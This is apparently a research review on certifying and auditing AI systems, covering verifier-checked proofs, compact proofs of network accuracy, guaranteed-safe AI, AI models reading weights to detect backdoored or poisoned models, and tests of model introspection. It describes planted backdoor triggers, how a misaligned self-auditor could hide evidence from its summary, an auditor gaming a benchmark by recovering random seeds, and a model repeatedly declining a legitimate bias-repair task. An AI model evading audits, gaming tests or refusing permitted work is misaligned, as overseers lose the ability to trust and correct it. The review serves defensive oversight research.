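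Suppose a computer can quickly check whether a network has broken a precisely stated rule. Then the claim that no prompt up to a certain length makes the network break that rule falls in this class, so a fast verifier could become almost certain of it by questioning a much more powerful system it did not trust. This answers part of Gumbau Mezquita's dilemma about supervisors, since the verifier can be far weaker than the system it checks. But Shamir's theorem puts no limit on the prover's work. An honest prover might need about as much computation as trying every prompt, which no AI system could do.

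### Models that prove their answers

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, trained a neural network to take the prover's role. They start from a task in which each input x has one right answer, F(x). The model gives an answer y and then tries to convince a verifier V, a program that people have written for that task. V must meet two conditions:

- Completeness: for every x, some honest prover can always get V to accept F(x).
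- Soundness: if y is wrong, no prover can get V to accept it with a probability above s, a small number fixed in advance.

Soundness has to hold against provers that know V's code and have far more computing power than V does. People establish it once by analysing V, and it does not depend on how the model was trained. A model's verifiability is the share of typical inputs on which it convinces V. A model with verifiability β must be right on at least a share β − s of those inputs.

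For their experiment, Amit and colleagues chose the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two given numbers exactly. For 212 and 159 it is 53. The proof is a pair of whole numbers, here 1 and −1, and the verifier makes two checks:

1. 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53.
2. 53 divides both 212 (four times) and 159 (three times).

Any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides every combination like the one in the first check, so it divides 53 and cannot be larger than 53. Both checks are necessary. A claimed answer of 1 passes the second check but fails the first, because every combination of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53. A claimed answer of 106 can pass the first check, since 2 × 212 − 2 × 159 = 106, but it fails the second because 106 does not divide 159. In this system s is zero, so no prover can get a wrong answer accepted.

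Amit and colleagues propose two ways to train such a model. In transcript learning, the model imitates examples of answers with proofs that the verifier accepted. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, it learns from those of its own attempts that the verifier accepts, so it must already succeed some of the time. The experiment used transcript learning to train a model with between six and seven million parameters on numbers up to 10,000. In one version, the examples also included some of the intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to calculate the greatest common divisor. The test used 1,000 new pairs of numbers.

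| Training examples | Right answers | Answers right and proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.7% |

A failed proof was weak evidence of a wrong answer. The model trained without intermediate steps failed to prove 39.7 per cent of its answers, but nearly all of those answers were right. Models trained with intermediate steps also proved answers for pairs that need more steps than their training examples showed, so they had learned to do more than copy out the algorithm.

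These proofs certify one answer at a time. Someone who runs the verifier on the answer 53 can rely on that answer, but has to run it again for the next one, and never learns anything about the model's goals. If developers used only proved answers, a misaligned model could not mislead them with false ones, but it could still deliberately fail to produce a proved answer when one would help them.

The method also needs a task for which people can write V. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) trains the verifier as well, which would extend the method to less well-defined tasks, but then someone has to establish that the trained verifier is sound. A human verifier raises a similar problem because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, the classical theory assumes that the verifier carries out every check exactly, and people make mistakes.

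### From one answer to a whole network

A certificate for a network has to cover every input in some range. Recording the network's output on each input usually takes far too long, but someone who understands how the network works can often write a shorter proof.

An invented network has two inputs, x and y, each a whole number from 0 to 9, and should answer "yes" when x + y is at least 10. Training has produced a single unit that answers "yes" when 1.04x + 0.95y − 9.5 is above zero. An auditor inspects the weights and suggests that the network adds its inputs. The ideal version would calculate x + y − 9.5. Since x + y is a whole number, this ideal value is always at least 0.5 away from zero, and its sign always gives the right answer.

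The real network differs from the ideal one by 0.04x − 0.05y. A cautious auditor who knows only the sizes of the two errors assumes they add up, which gives a difference of at most 0.04 × 9 + 0.05 × 9 = 0.81. The real network must therefore be right whenever the ideal value is more than 0.81 from zero, which is true unless x + y is 9 or 10. Those sums account for 19 of the 100 possible inputs, so the auditor has proved, without running the network, that it is at least 81 per cent accurate.

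An auditor who also notices that the errors have opposite signs can prove a stronger result about the same network. The difference then lies between −0.45 and 0.36, which is never enough to change the answer, so the network is 100 per cent accurate.

For a network with ten inputs, the auditor could compare ten weights with the ideal ones instead of running ten billion combinations of inputs. But if each weight were off by 0.05, the cautious bound on the difference would be 4.5, and the auditor could certify far fewer inputs, even if the errors mostly cancelled out in practice.

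Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this with real trained networks. They trained 151 small transformers, each with about 8,300 weights, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks solve the task by paying more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each step up, and copying whatever they attend to. Gross and colleagues turned this understanding into 102 proof strategies, which traded length against how much they proved:

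| Proof strategy | Calculations needed | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only simplified inputs | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use most of the interpretation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second strategy uses the fact that if one of these networks is right on certain simpler inputs, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more complicated inputs built from them. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the accuracy it guarantees by less than five percentage points. The third strategy's proof is another 16 times shorter but guarantees much less, because it replaces parts of the network with approximations. Each approximation is close, but Gross and colleagues could not show that the small errors cancel out, so they had to assume the worst combination. In one case the resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger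 than the real error. They suspected that for many networks there may be no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used a similar method on 100 networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. They proved an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to run every input. They proved nothing for roughly half, and many of those did not work the way the explanation described.

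The verifier takes the weights and an interpretation of them, and computes a lower bound on the network's accuracy that never exceeds the true value, even if the interpretation is wrong. A self-audit needs this property because a model could supply a false interpretation of its own weights, which would weaken the bound without making it invalid. In the adding example, if an auditor claimed that the network multiplies its inputs, the real weights would be so far from the ideal weights under that interpretation that the verifier could prove almost nothing about the network's accuracy.

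### How large a network

Since then, researchers have worked with much larger networks but have mostly proved narrower claims about them. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to automate the writing of compact proofs, using an auxiliary network that describes a model's activations at many layers at once. On a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the errors were too large to prove anything about the whole model, though the method gave a useful bound within a single layer. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove statements about what a transformer attends to, but only for inputs close to one they have already examined.

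General-purpose verifiers mostly prove that small changes to one input, such as a photograph, leave a network's answer unchanged. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, spread this work over two processors and calculated bounds for a network with about a billion weights. But almost all the weights were in a single layer, and bounds from the methods that need the least computation loosen rapidly as layers are added.

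Complete proofs are possible for larger networks that are designed to be easy to check. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Spec2Weights*, studied 15 networks whose weights an AI model had written from a description of the task, without training. They certified 12 of them on every input in a stated range, usually in under a minute. The largest, with about 195,000 weights, detects check in chess. Another tests whether a 16-digit card number is valid and is provably right on all 10¹⁶ possibilities. Unlike weights produced by ordinary training, these are mostly small whole numbers or simple fractions, which makes the arithmetic exact.

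The proofs also revealed some limits. A network that finds the shortest route through a graph is exact up to a distance of 4,096 and returns 4,096 for anything longer. Another gives the day of the week for dates from 1600 to 2399, but outside that range it may return the wrong day without warning. The certificates do not hold on processors that use less precise arithmetic.

For language models of the size people use, the strongest guarantees cover one prompt at a time. In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) treat a model's possible replies as a tree that branches at every token, with an exact probability on each branch. Their program explores the most likely branches first. If the acceptable replies found so far have a total probability of 62 per cent and the unacceptable ones 15 per cent, the chance of an acceptable reply must be between 62 and 85 per cent. They ran the program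 on models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

In one experiment, the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3 continued 300 prompts chosen to draw out toxic language. The program proved that the chance of an acceptable continuation was below 90 per cent for 279 prompts and at least 90 per cent for one, and left the other 20 undecided. Replies were limited to 32 tokens because the tree quickly becomes too large. A particular toxicity classifier determined which continuations counted as acceptable. Wadhwa and colleagues accept that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so their guarantees depend on how well the test used in its place identifies harm.

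### A proof also needs a model of the world

A network's weights determine only how it turns input numbers into output numbers, so an auditor must also make assumptions about the world to prove anything about what happens to people. If a network controls a drug pump, a proof that no dose exceeds 10 milligrams does not by itself establish that the patient will be safe.

Suppose the pump gives a 10-milligram dose every six hours, and patients clear at least half of the drug in their bodies between doses. If a patient has at most 20 milligrams just after one dose, at most 10 remain before the next, which brings the total back to at most 20. So a patient who starts with none of the drug can never have more than 20 milligrams, and if that amount is harmless, the pump is safe. But a patient with weak kidneys might clear only a quarter between doses, and the total could then climb towards 40 milligrams.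 The proof would still be valid, but its assumption about how quickly patients clear the drug would be false.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024), a position paper, proposes making these assumptions explicit. It defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative guarantee based on three components:

- a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings (in the example, how fast patients clear the drug);
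- a safety specification, which sets out the acceptable outcomes (never more than 20 milligrams in the body);
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

The world model does not have to be complete. Where the people writing it are unsure, they can allow for more possibilities than will really occur. For instance, they could assume only that patients clear at least a quarter of the drug. The pump would then fail verification until somebody lowered the dose, which might leave other patients with less of the drug than they need.

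Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that with this approach "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality, and he would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* compares the proposal with the models that structural engineers use to estimate how much load a bridge can bear. Dickson thinks the proposal's supporters hope for much stronger guarantees than engineers get from such models.

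One reply to Dickson's post argues, like Melo and colleagues, that engineers can design new systems to be verifiable, and the card-number network shows that this can work. The reply also points out that physicists have a complete theory of the forces that matter in everyday life. This supports the argument less, since nobody can calculate from particle physics how quickly a particular patient's kidneys will clear a drug.

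The critics seem right that the world model is the hardest part for an AI system that acts freely among people. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety among its research areas but notes that such world models remain difficult to build. It also suggests moving some of what a network has learned into verified code, and illustrates how far this might go with the example of a physicist, who can usually write a program to steer a rocket but not one that recognises their mother the way they do.

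Long computer-written proofs like the one for Fermat's theorem make the verifier's part of the programme more practical. They help much less with the world model and the specification. An AI system could draft both, but people would still have to test the model against reality and validate the specification.

### Proving the right statement

The statement of Fermat's theorem was easy to check because it fits on one line and Mathlib already had a version to compare with the one the agents proved. Alignment has no accepted formal statement, so there is nothing to compare a certificate's statement with.

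People could instead specify outcomes they want to rule out and ask for a proof that each will not happen. Such a proof does not depend on the system being aligned. If a planning system proposes a course of treatment and proves that the amount of the drug in the patient's body will stay below 20 milligrams, doctors can rely on that limit as far as they trust the world model, even if the planner would prefer to harm the patient. But a planner with that aim could still choose the least beneficial treatment that stays below the limit.

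## Experiments in which AI models read network weights

Nobody can yet prove much about a large language model as a whole, so a self-audit today would have to rely on inspection. Since November 2026, several groups have tested how well current models can inspect the weights of other networks.

### How much there is to read

Leading AI companies do not usually publish the size of their best models. Suppose that one has a trillion weights and can take in a million tokens at a time, a limit called its context window. If a weight such as −0.0371 takes up about five tokens, the weights would take up about five trillion tokens, enough to fill the window five million times. At one window a minute, the model would need about nine and a half years to read them all once. Thousands of copies could share the work, but each would see only a small part of the network and would have to pass on a summary.

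By the same estimate, a network with 17,000 weights takes up 85,000 tokens, and one with 172,000 weights nearly fills the context window. A network with 190 million weights, which is small for a language model, would need almost a billion tokens, so an auditor has to use software to examine even a model of that size.

### Reading the raw numbers

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked mostly with networks small enough to print. In one experiment, they gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a network that played a simple video game and asked it to name the game without using tools. It correctly identified all four games tested: Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) describes how Astra repaired a small driving network, with 171,664 weights, whose car kept stalling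 at a ramp. Astra changed 3.5 per cent of the weights in a single reply, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs.

The games were easier to recognise than they might seem. Each network received its game as a ten-by-ten grid, with separate inputs labelled "agent", "moving objects" and so on. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) used three lines of code to measure how strongly a network responds to each square, and drew the result as a heatmap. In the Breakout heatmap, the player's paddle appears as a line along the bottom. This pattern arises because training barely changes the weights for squares where nothing ever appears.

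In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute (2026) repeated the game test three times for each network. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game 12 times out of 12. Both did no better than chance when the team shuffled the weights within each layer, so they had been using the weights and not just guessing likely games.

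The team then trained networks on three games of its own choosing, so Astra could not have seen the weights before. Astra recovered where things were on the board but missed much of how the games worked:

| Game | What Astra worked out | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Whac-A-Mole | The nine holes, the dangers in some of them and the game's name | The player hits a mole by staying still, not by stepping on it |
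| An asteroid falls towards a spaceship that shoots at it | The target moves along the bottom row, and the player has to dodge moving hazards | The ship fires the hazards |
| A shooter moves along the middle row | In one attempt out of three, that "up" and "down" fire shots | A missed shot comes back round the other side of the screen |

The right-hand column matters more for an audit. Someone checking a medical assistant, for example, already knows that it responds to questions about drugs, but needs to find out what it does with those questions.

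In all three attempts, Astra described the asteroid game fairly accurately but called it Frogger, an arcade classic. Goworek and colleagues could not tell whether Astra had a habit of guessing familiar names or had reasonably inferred Frogger from a similar layout. Claude Opus 5.5 does seem to guess familiar names. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) tested it on small image classifiers and found that it named CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs, as the training data even for networks trained on images of fast food. An auditor with this habit would tend to report that an unusual model is normal.

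Networks that Astra had written were much easier to read. The Breakout network it wrote used only 815 of its 20,486 weights, mostly as on-off switches. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Opus 5.5 to translate this network into ordinary code without running it, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. However, writing networks this way works best when a few rules are enough for the task. On handwritten digits, Astra's networks were right about half the time, while a trained network of the same shape scored 97 per cent.

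### Repairing a language model

The result that drew most attention involved Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with 800 million weights. Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to make Qwen better at mathematics without training it. Astra changed 0.016 per cent of the weights, and Qwen's score on a set of 500 problems rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent.

Qwen had been getting stuck in loops, repeating itself until it ran out of space. According to Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, 93 per cent of its answers ended this way before the edit and 33 per cent afterwards. Astra wrote short texts with and without repetition and compared Qwen's activations on them. The difference gave it a direction, a list of numbers d, that was associated with looping. A layer's output is a sum y = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …, where each a is an activation and each w is a column of weights. Astra subtracted multiples of d from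 some of the columns. If column i loses cᵢd, the new output is

y′ = y − (c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + …)d

so the layer now pushes the network away from looping, by an amount that depends on the current activations.

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, identify this as a special case of activation steering, a known technique that changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed direction to its activations. Simpler methods give similar results. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, used a standard optimisation method to find, in a couple of minutes, a comparable edit that changed an eighth as many weights. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, trained a small fraction of Qwen's weights for a few minutes and reached about 46 per cent, against 52 per cent for Astra's edit in the same test. Combining the two kinds of edit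 gave 62 per cent.

In *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, Honnibal (2026) objected that the MIT team had presented two abilities as one. Astra read raw numbers only in experiments on networks with up to 172,000 weights. In every experiment on a real language model, it wrote code instead, and for the Qwen repair it could also run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems.

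An auditor can use familiar techniques, so the lack of novelty is not a serious problem here. It matters more that Astra could run Qwen and had a good idea of what to look for. Astra's instructions mentioned looping as a possible fault, and anyone who ran Qwen on a few problems would have seen it. A hidden goal, however, might not show up in practice problems.

Another of the MIT experiments was closer to an alignment audit. The team trained a 270-million-weight version of Gemma 3 to be sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users too readily. Astra tried four times to identify the sycophantic model from the weights alone and failed each time. When it could also see which words the models attended to in texts that Astra chose, it identified the sycophantic model in all three pairs it was given. Maier points out that guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

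### Picking out a poisoned model

Goworek and colleagues gave Astra harder versions of this task. Each time, they gave it the weights of two networks as text files, told it that one network was bad, and asked it to identify which. Astra could open the files but not run code.

Some tests used language models with 190 million weights that the team had trained. The poisoned models wrote gibberish whenever a secret keyword appeared. Other tests used adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how an existing model behaves.

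| The bad network | Astra's correct choices |
|---|---|
| A model poisoned throughout its training | 10 of 10 |
| A model poisoned by extra training at the end | 7 of 10 |
| An adapter that made a model lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 |
| An adapter with a backdoor | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32, at two levels of effort |

Random guessing would get at least seven out of ten right 17 per cent of the time, so the second result is weak evidence of any ability. Chance is a less likely explanation for 23 correct choices in 32 trials, although those trials all reused the same four adapters. On backdoored adapters, Astra did no better than chance.

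Astra did not find the trigger or describe the harmful behaviour in any run. It made its ten correct choices because it noticed that the poisoned model had trained values for some rare tokens that the clean model had never learned, and it mistook them for the trigger. The team thinks these values were by-products of the gibberish, which drew on the whole vocabulary. Astra had therefore found a sign that something unusual had happened in training, but didn't know what.

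Choosing between two networks is also much easier than judging one. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, describes earlier tests in which a leading model, with tools for analysing the weights, picked the backdoored network in all 17 pairs. When it had to judge networks one at a time, it flagged only 2 of the 17. A system auditing itself would face the harder task, because it has no clean version of itself for comparison.

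### One page for each update

Bulut's main study has the most careful measurements so far of how often an AI auditor is right about a single network. It concerns a company that has a small model it trusts and receives an updated version from a supplier. The company has a short description of what the update should change, and wants to know whether the update does anything else that matters for security.

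The updates in the study were versions of Gemma 3 that wrote code for web requests. In the backdoored versions, a secret phrase made the code contact a different address. For example, a request meant for billing.northwind.test would go to billing.northwind.invalid.

The auditor, again Astra, never saw the weights. A fixed script compared the old and new versions and produced a page with two tables of 40 rows. One table listed the tokens most closely associated with the changes in each layer. The script made the other as follows:

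1. It took a token that appears in typical answers, such as "test".
2. It fed this token into part of the last layer of each version and compared the outputs.
3. It listed the five tokens that the update made that part of the network favour most.
4. It noted how many of 22 harmless updates favoured the same token there.

For a backdoored update, the row for "test" might start with "invalid" and show that none of the harmless updates had the same change. Astra read the page, the brief and six sample tasks, then described anything suspicious and gave a probability that the update did something it shouldn't. Bulut counted any probability above 50 per cent as a flag.

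Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean ones. Astra clearly based these verdicts on the evidence it was given. When Bulut deleted the rows that showed the change, Astra flagged none of the 47, but when Bulut deleted the same number of other rows, it flagged 41. When the brief permitted the new address, Astra flagged only one.

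If one update in ten contained this backdoor, a clean report would, at these rates, reduce the chance that an update is backdoored from 10 per cent to about 1.7 per cent. That would be useful to a company, but it applies only to the kind of change the page was designed to reveal. Astra flagged 6 of 15 updates that added a web request, and none of 12 that changed a single character of the address. After a clean report, an update would be about as likely as before to contain a one-character change.

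It also missed all 48 backdoored adapters. The adapters left the examined part of the last layer unchanged, so the second table was empty. Bulut tried two kinds of adapter and one page design, and a different page design might have caught the backdoored adapters.

It isn't clear how much Astra contributed. A simple program that looked for unexpected words in the rows about addresses also flagged 40 of the 47, though it wrongly flagged 26 of the 320 clean updates. Averaged over several kinds of test, the program was right 88.8 per cent of the time and Astra 92.8 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The supplier did not know how the audit worked, so Bulut's results don't show how well the audit would catch a supplier trying to evade it.

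Any self-audit of a large model would have the same weakness, because the auditor can find only what its summary of the weights shows. A misaligned system that wrote its own summarising script could leave out the rows that would reveal its misalignment and then accurately describe the rest. Overseers could write the script themselves and keep it short enough to check, as with a proof checker. They would still have to work out which calculations could reveal a bad goal, whereas Bulut's page was designed to reveal a planted change of a known kind.

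### Whether the weights add anything

Bulut also tried a cheaper audit that ran the models. The old and new versions each processed the six sample tasks with their correct answers, and a script listed the tokens that the update had made more likely. Using this list, Astra flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored updates and 41 of the 48 adapters. None of the tasks contained the trigger, but running the model still revealed the backdoor because it had slightly changed the model's probabilities even when it did not fire.

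Liu and Yang (2026) compared the two approaches more directly in *Computation, not weight access*. They trained networks to predict deaths among simulated patients with bleeding around the brain, and planted a relationship in some of the networks, such as a risk that starts to rise only when a blood test result is above 6. Astra had to work out what each network had learned.

With the weights in its prompt and no tools, Astra found the planted relationship in all 12 attempts on networks with 353 weights. On networks with 3,457 weights, it found the relationship in only four of six, and its answers varied widely between attempts. When it could run calculations, it succeeded in all 39 attempts, on networks with up to 38,401 weights, and raised no false alarms in 21 tests of networks with nothing planted. It did just as well when the calculation tool gave it access to the networks' predictions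 but not their weights.

Liu and Yang's result shows that an auditor doesn't need access to the weights when sampling works. This is a problem for self-audit, which depends on the weights revealing something that tests miss. But these networks had at most 20 inputs and their outputs changed smoothly, so an auditor could learn most of what they did by testing them on enough patients. Sampling is less useful on a language model, where a well-made backdoor might leave no trace until the trigger appears. The result doesn't establish how much access to the weights helps when sampling fails.

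Liu and Yang's networks also illustrate the need for a specification. One was trained on data that under-recorded deaths among women farmers over 65, so it underestimated their risk. When Liu and Yang asked Astra to find or repair such distortions without tools, it declined 17 times out of 21. It often argued that nobody can identify a distortion without saying what the undistorted answer would be. Liu and Yang accept that this is mathematically correct, but Astra stopped declining after they told it to choose a sensible standard and state it. An AI auditing its own goals for distortion would also have to choose a standard.

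Specialised models may be better than general-purpose ones at reading weights. Liu and Yang describe Weight Oracles, a project that trained a three-billion-parameter language model to diagnose faults such as backdoors in small transformers. The model reads the raw weights and leaves some calculations to ordinary code. Overseers could use such a model as an auditor.

### Questions that the weights can settle

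Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, found a clearer case in which weights help. They gave Astra 1,461 problems about small networks. It could write code to analyse the weights but could run a network at most 50 times.

Astra solved all 448 problems in which the weights and the question fully determined the answer. One network contained six counters that started over at different intervals, and Astra had to determine after how many steps each output would repeat. The answer could exceed ten trillion steps, while a single run covered only 1,024, so testing could not have given it. Astra read the length of each counter's cycle from the weights and worked out when the cycles would line up, just as counters that restart every 4 and every 6 steps line up every 12.

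Some of these problems required a certificate in the sense used here. For example, Astra had to decide whether two networks always agree to within a small tolerance, and supply either a proof that a program could check or an input on which they differ by more than that. It solved all 15 verification problems that can be answered from the weights alone.

Astra did worse when the answer depended on real data that it had not seen, solving 514 of 742 such problems. In one problem, it had to rewrite a dog classifier so that each pair of similar breeds became a single class. Astra averaged the weights for the two breeds and failed on all ten networks. For example, if a photograph of a pug scores 10 for "pug", 2 for its look-alike and 8 for a third breed, the averaged class scores 6, so the classifier outputs the third breed. Taking the larger of each pair of weights worked on eight of the ten networks.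 In most of its failures, Astra had never run the network to check its assumption.

One group of problems resembled the decision a system would face after editing itself. Astra had to identify which of ten proposed repairs would restore a damaged classifier's accuracy to a given level. On the versions of the problem where the proposed repairs came closest to that level, Astra got 2 of 27 right.

A newer model has already done much better. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani gave GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to Astra, ten tasks on which Astra had done worst. On the problems involving unseen photographs, the score rose from 1 out of 15 to 14 out of 15.

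Judging alignment seems closer to the problems about unseen data, because a weight file doesn't list the situations a system will meet or what its overseers would want in each. An auditor has to supply both from its knowledge of the world. The dog classifier shows that a system can read every number correctly and still reach a false conclusion because of an unchecked assumption.

### From planted faults to a system's own goals

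Researchers planted most of the faults in these audits, and planting can leave traces that a goal acquired in ordinary training would not. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani found that Astra sometimes solved early versions of their problems by working out the random seed used to generate a network's initial weights, then recreating those weights and reading off the hidden answer. After they closed this loophole, Astra's score on one task fell from four out of five to zero. An auditor can therefore score well by detecting how experimenters planted a fault, but this would not help it find an unintended one.

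A planted fault is also usually a small change to a model that somebody already trusts. Bulut's method subtracts the trusted version and examines the difference. The developers of a new model could subtract an earlier stage of its training, but any bad disposition already present at that stage would cancel out.

Most of these audits tested whether an AI model could find a fault, whereas a certificate has to establish that there is none. In a study of radiotherapy networks that Liu and Yang describe, Claude Opus 5.5 named the planted flaw in 16 of 18 networks but had more difficulty judging a healthy one. Bulut mentions a larger project in which two AI auditors could run language models with 8 to 31 billion weights as well as read their weights. They examined 103 public models that the researchers had not altered, and one auditor gave no verdict on 102 of them.

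None of these experiments gave a leading model its own weights. Outside researchers could not do this with Astra or Claude, because OpenAI and Anthropic keep those weights private. They could try it with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download and which named the right game 11 times out of 12 in the Turing Institute's tests. But Kimi would have to use the same kinds of scripts and summaries as any other auditor, so it is hard to see how inspecting its own network would give it an advantage. Any advantage a system has in auditing itself would more likely come from knowledge it can use without reading the weights file. Researchers have begun to train models to describe changes to their own weights without reading the file.

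## Experiments in which models report their own trained behaviour

A model might describe its own dispositions without inspecting its weights, because it uses those weights to compute every answer. But another model could also describe those dispositions by studying the first model's behaviour. The first model's own account adds something only if it draws on information that an outsider with the same evidence lacks, an advantage Li calls privileged access.

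### Testing for privileged access

The standard test comes from Felix Binder and colleagues, who described it in *Looking Inward* in 2024. It compares two models, M1 and M2, as predictors of M1:

1. Researchers record how M1 responds to many prompts.
2. They train M1 on these records to predict properties of its own responses.
3. They train M2 on the same records to predict the same properties of M1's responses.
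4. They ask both models how M1 would respond to new prompts.

Binder's team trained two models, M1 and M2, on records of M1's behaviour. If the records were all that mattered, M2 should predict M1's behaviour as well as M1 does. M1 predicted it better, and the team concluded that M1 had information about itself that could not be inferred from the training data.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a similar result for explanations. A model explained its own behaviour, and a model from an unrelated family used the explanation to predict the first model's behaviour. Models' explanations of themselves helped more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. The Gemma 3 models, which do not reason in writing first, also had this advantage, so it does not seem to depend on a model consulting its own written reasoning, as some of the others could.

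Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no such advantage. They started from odd behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma 3 misstated the range of random numbers that a short program produces. After an investigating agent renamed two of the program's variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts. Karvonen and colleagues collected thousands of such experiments and trained models to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change the response. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, on data about themselves and on data about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own.

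*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with an outside view based on how other models behave, and found that the descriptions were largely generic. More capable models did no better at describing themselves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the evidence on privileged access as mixed, which seems right.

### Introspection or inference

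M1 could win Binder's test merely because models are better at predicting models that resemble them, and no model resembles M1 more closely than M1 itself. When Siyuan Song and colleagues tested models' judgements about language, similarity explained most of the models' advantage in reporting on themselves, according to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* attributes the advantage to a model's access to the abstractions it has learned, but acknowledges that this does not show the model is aware of its own processing. Similarity could still help an auditor, but a closely related model would have most of the same advantage, and probably many of the audited model's faults.

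A model can also appear to introspect when it is inferring from evidence that anyone could see. Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, asked models about their temperature, a setting that controls how randomly they choose words. A model might infer a high temperature from its own erratic text, as any other reader could. Song and colleagues therefore count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. The models they tested could seem to introspect under a looser definition but fail this one. Zakharova (2025), in *Missing the Subject*, also argues that the looser definition is too permissive.

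*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examines two kinds of experiment that seemed to show introspection. In one, researchers sort sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, show the model some examples, and ask it to sort new sentences the same way. Simple classifiers given only the words did as well as the model, so the model may also have relied on the words.

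In the other experiment, researchers insert a concept into a model's activations and ask the model what it notices. Singh and colleagues added trials in which, without inserting anything, they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Two models that had detected real insertions often reported an insertion in these trials too. They still confused the two cases when the researchers offered the prompt as a possible explanation. The models may have noticed only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, but they do not conclude that models lack the ability.

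The distinction matters for a self-audit because a model that infers its dispositions from its past behaviour will miss any it has never acted on, as would an overseer who had read the same transcripts. A more useful test is whether a model can report a disposition that its ordinary behaviour does not reveal, and researchers can set this up by training the model to have one.

### Training a model to describe a change to itself

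Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained models to describe how further training had changed them. Their method, diff interpretation tuning, works as follows:

1. Choose a topic, such as basketball, and a secret three-digit code. Train a small change to a model's weights that makes it bring up the topic only when a message starts with that code.
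2. Do this separately for thousands of topics, always starting from the same original model.
3. Train one adapter so that each changed model names its own topic when someone asks "What topic were you trained on?"
4. Attach the adapter to changed models that played no part in its training, and ask them the same question.

Let M be the original weights, Δᵢ the planted change for topic i and A the adapter. Training adjusts A to minimise the average of

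−log P(topic i | question; M + Δᵢ + A)

over all the planted changes. This quantity is small when the combined model gives the right topic a high probability. The model never receives Δᵢ as text. It answers with Δᵢ in place, and the adapter teaches it to put the effect into words.

The reporter is therefore the changed model with an adapter attached. It was trained on 4,660 examples with known answers, and Goel and colleagues tested it on another 100. For one small model, Qwen3-4B, the answers averaged 4.76 out of 5 for accuracy, even though the question did not contain the secret code. Without the adapter, the average was 1.21. A guesser that read the changed model's replies to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38, so those replies revealed very little about the trained behaviour.

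Goel and colleagues then trained a second adapter for a different task. Each changed model had learned to write news stories about one event, and had to supply the headline that the stories shared. Each adapter was good at its own task and almost useless at the other:

| Adapter trained to report | Score on hidden topics | Score on headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
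| No adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Before training the adapter, an overseer would therefore need some idea of what kind of change to look for. Goel and colleagues attribute this limitation to the narrow range of their examples and expect more varied ones to help.

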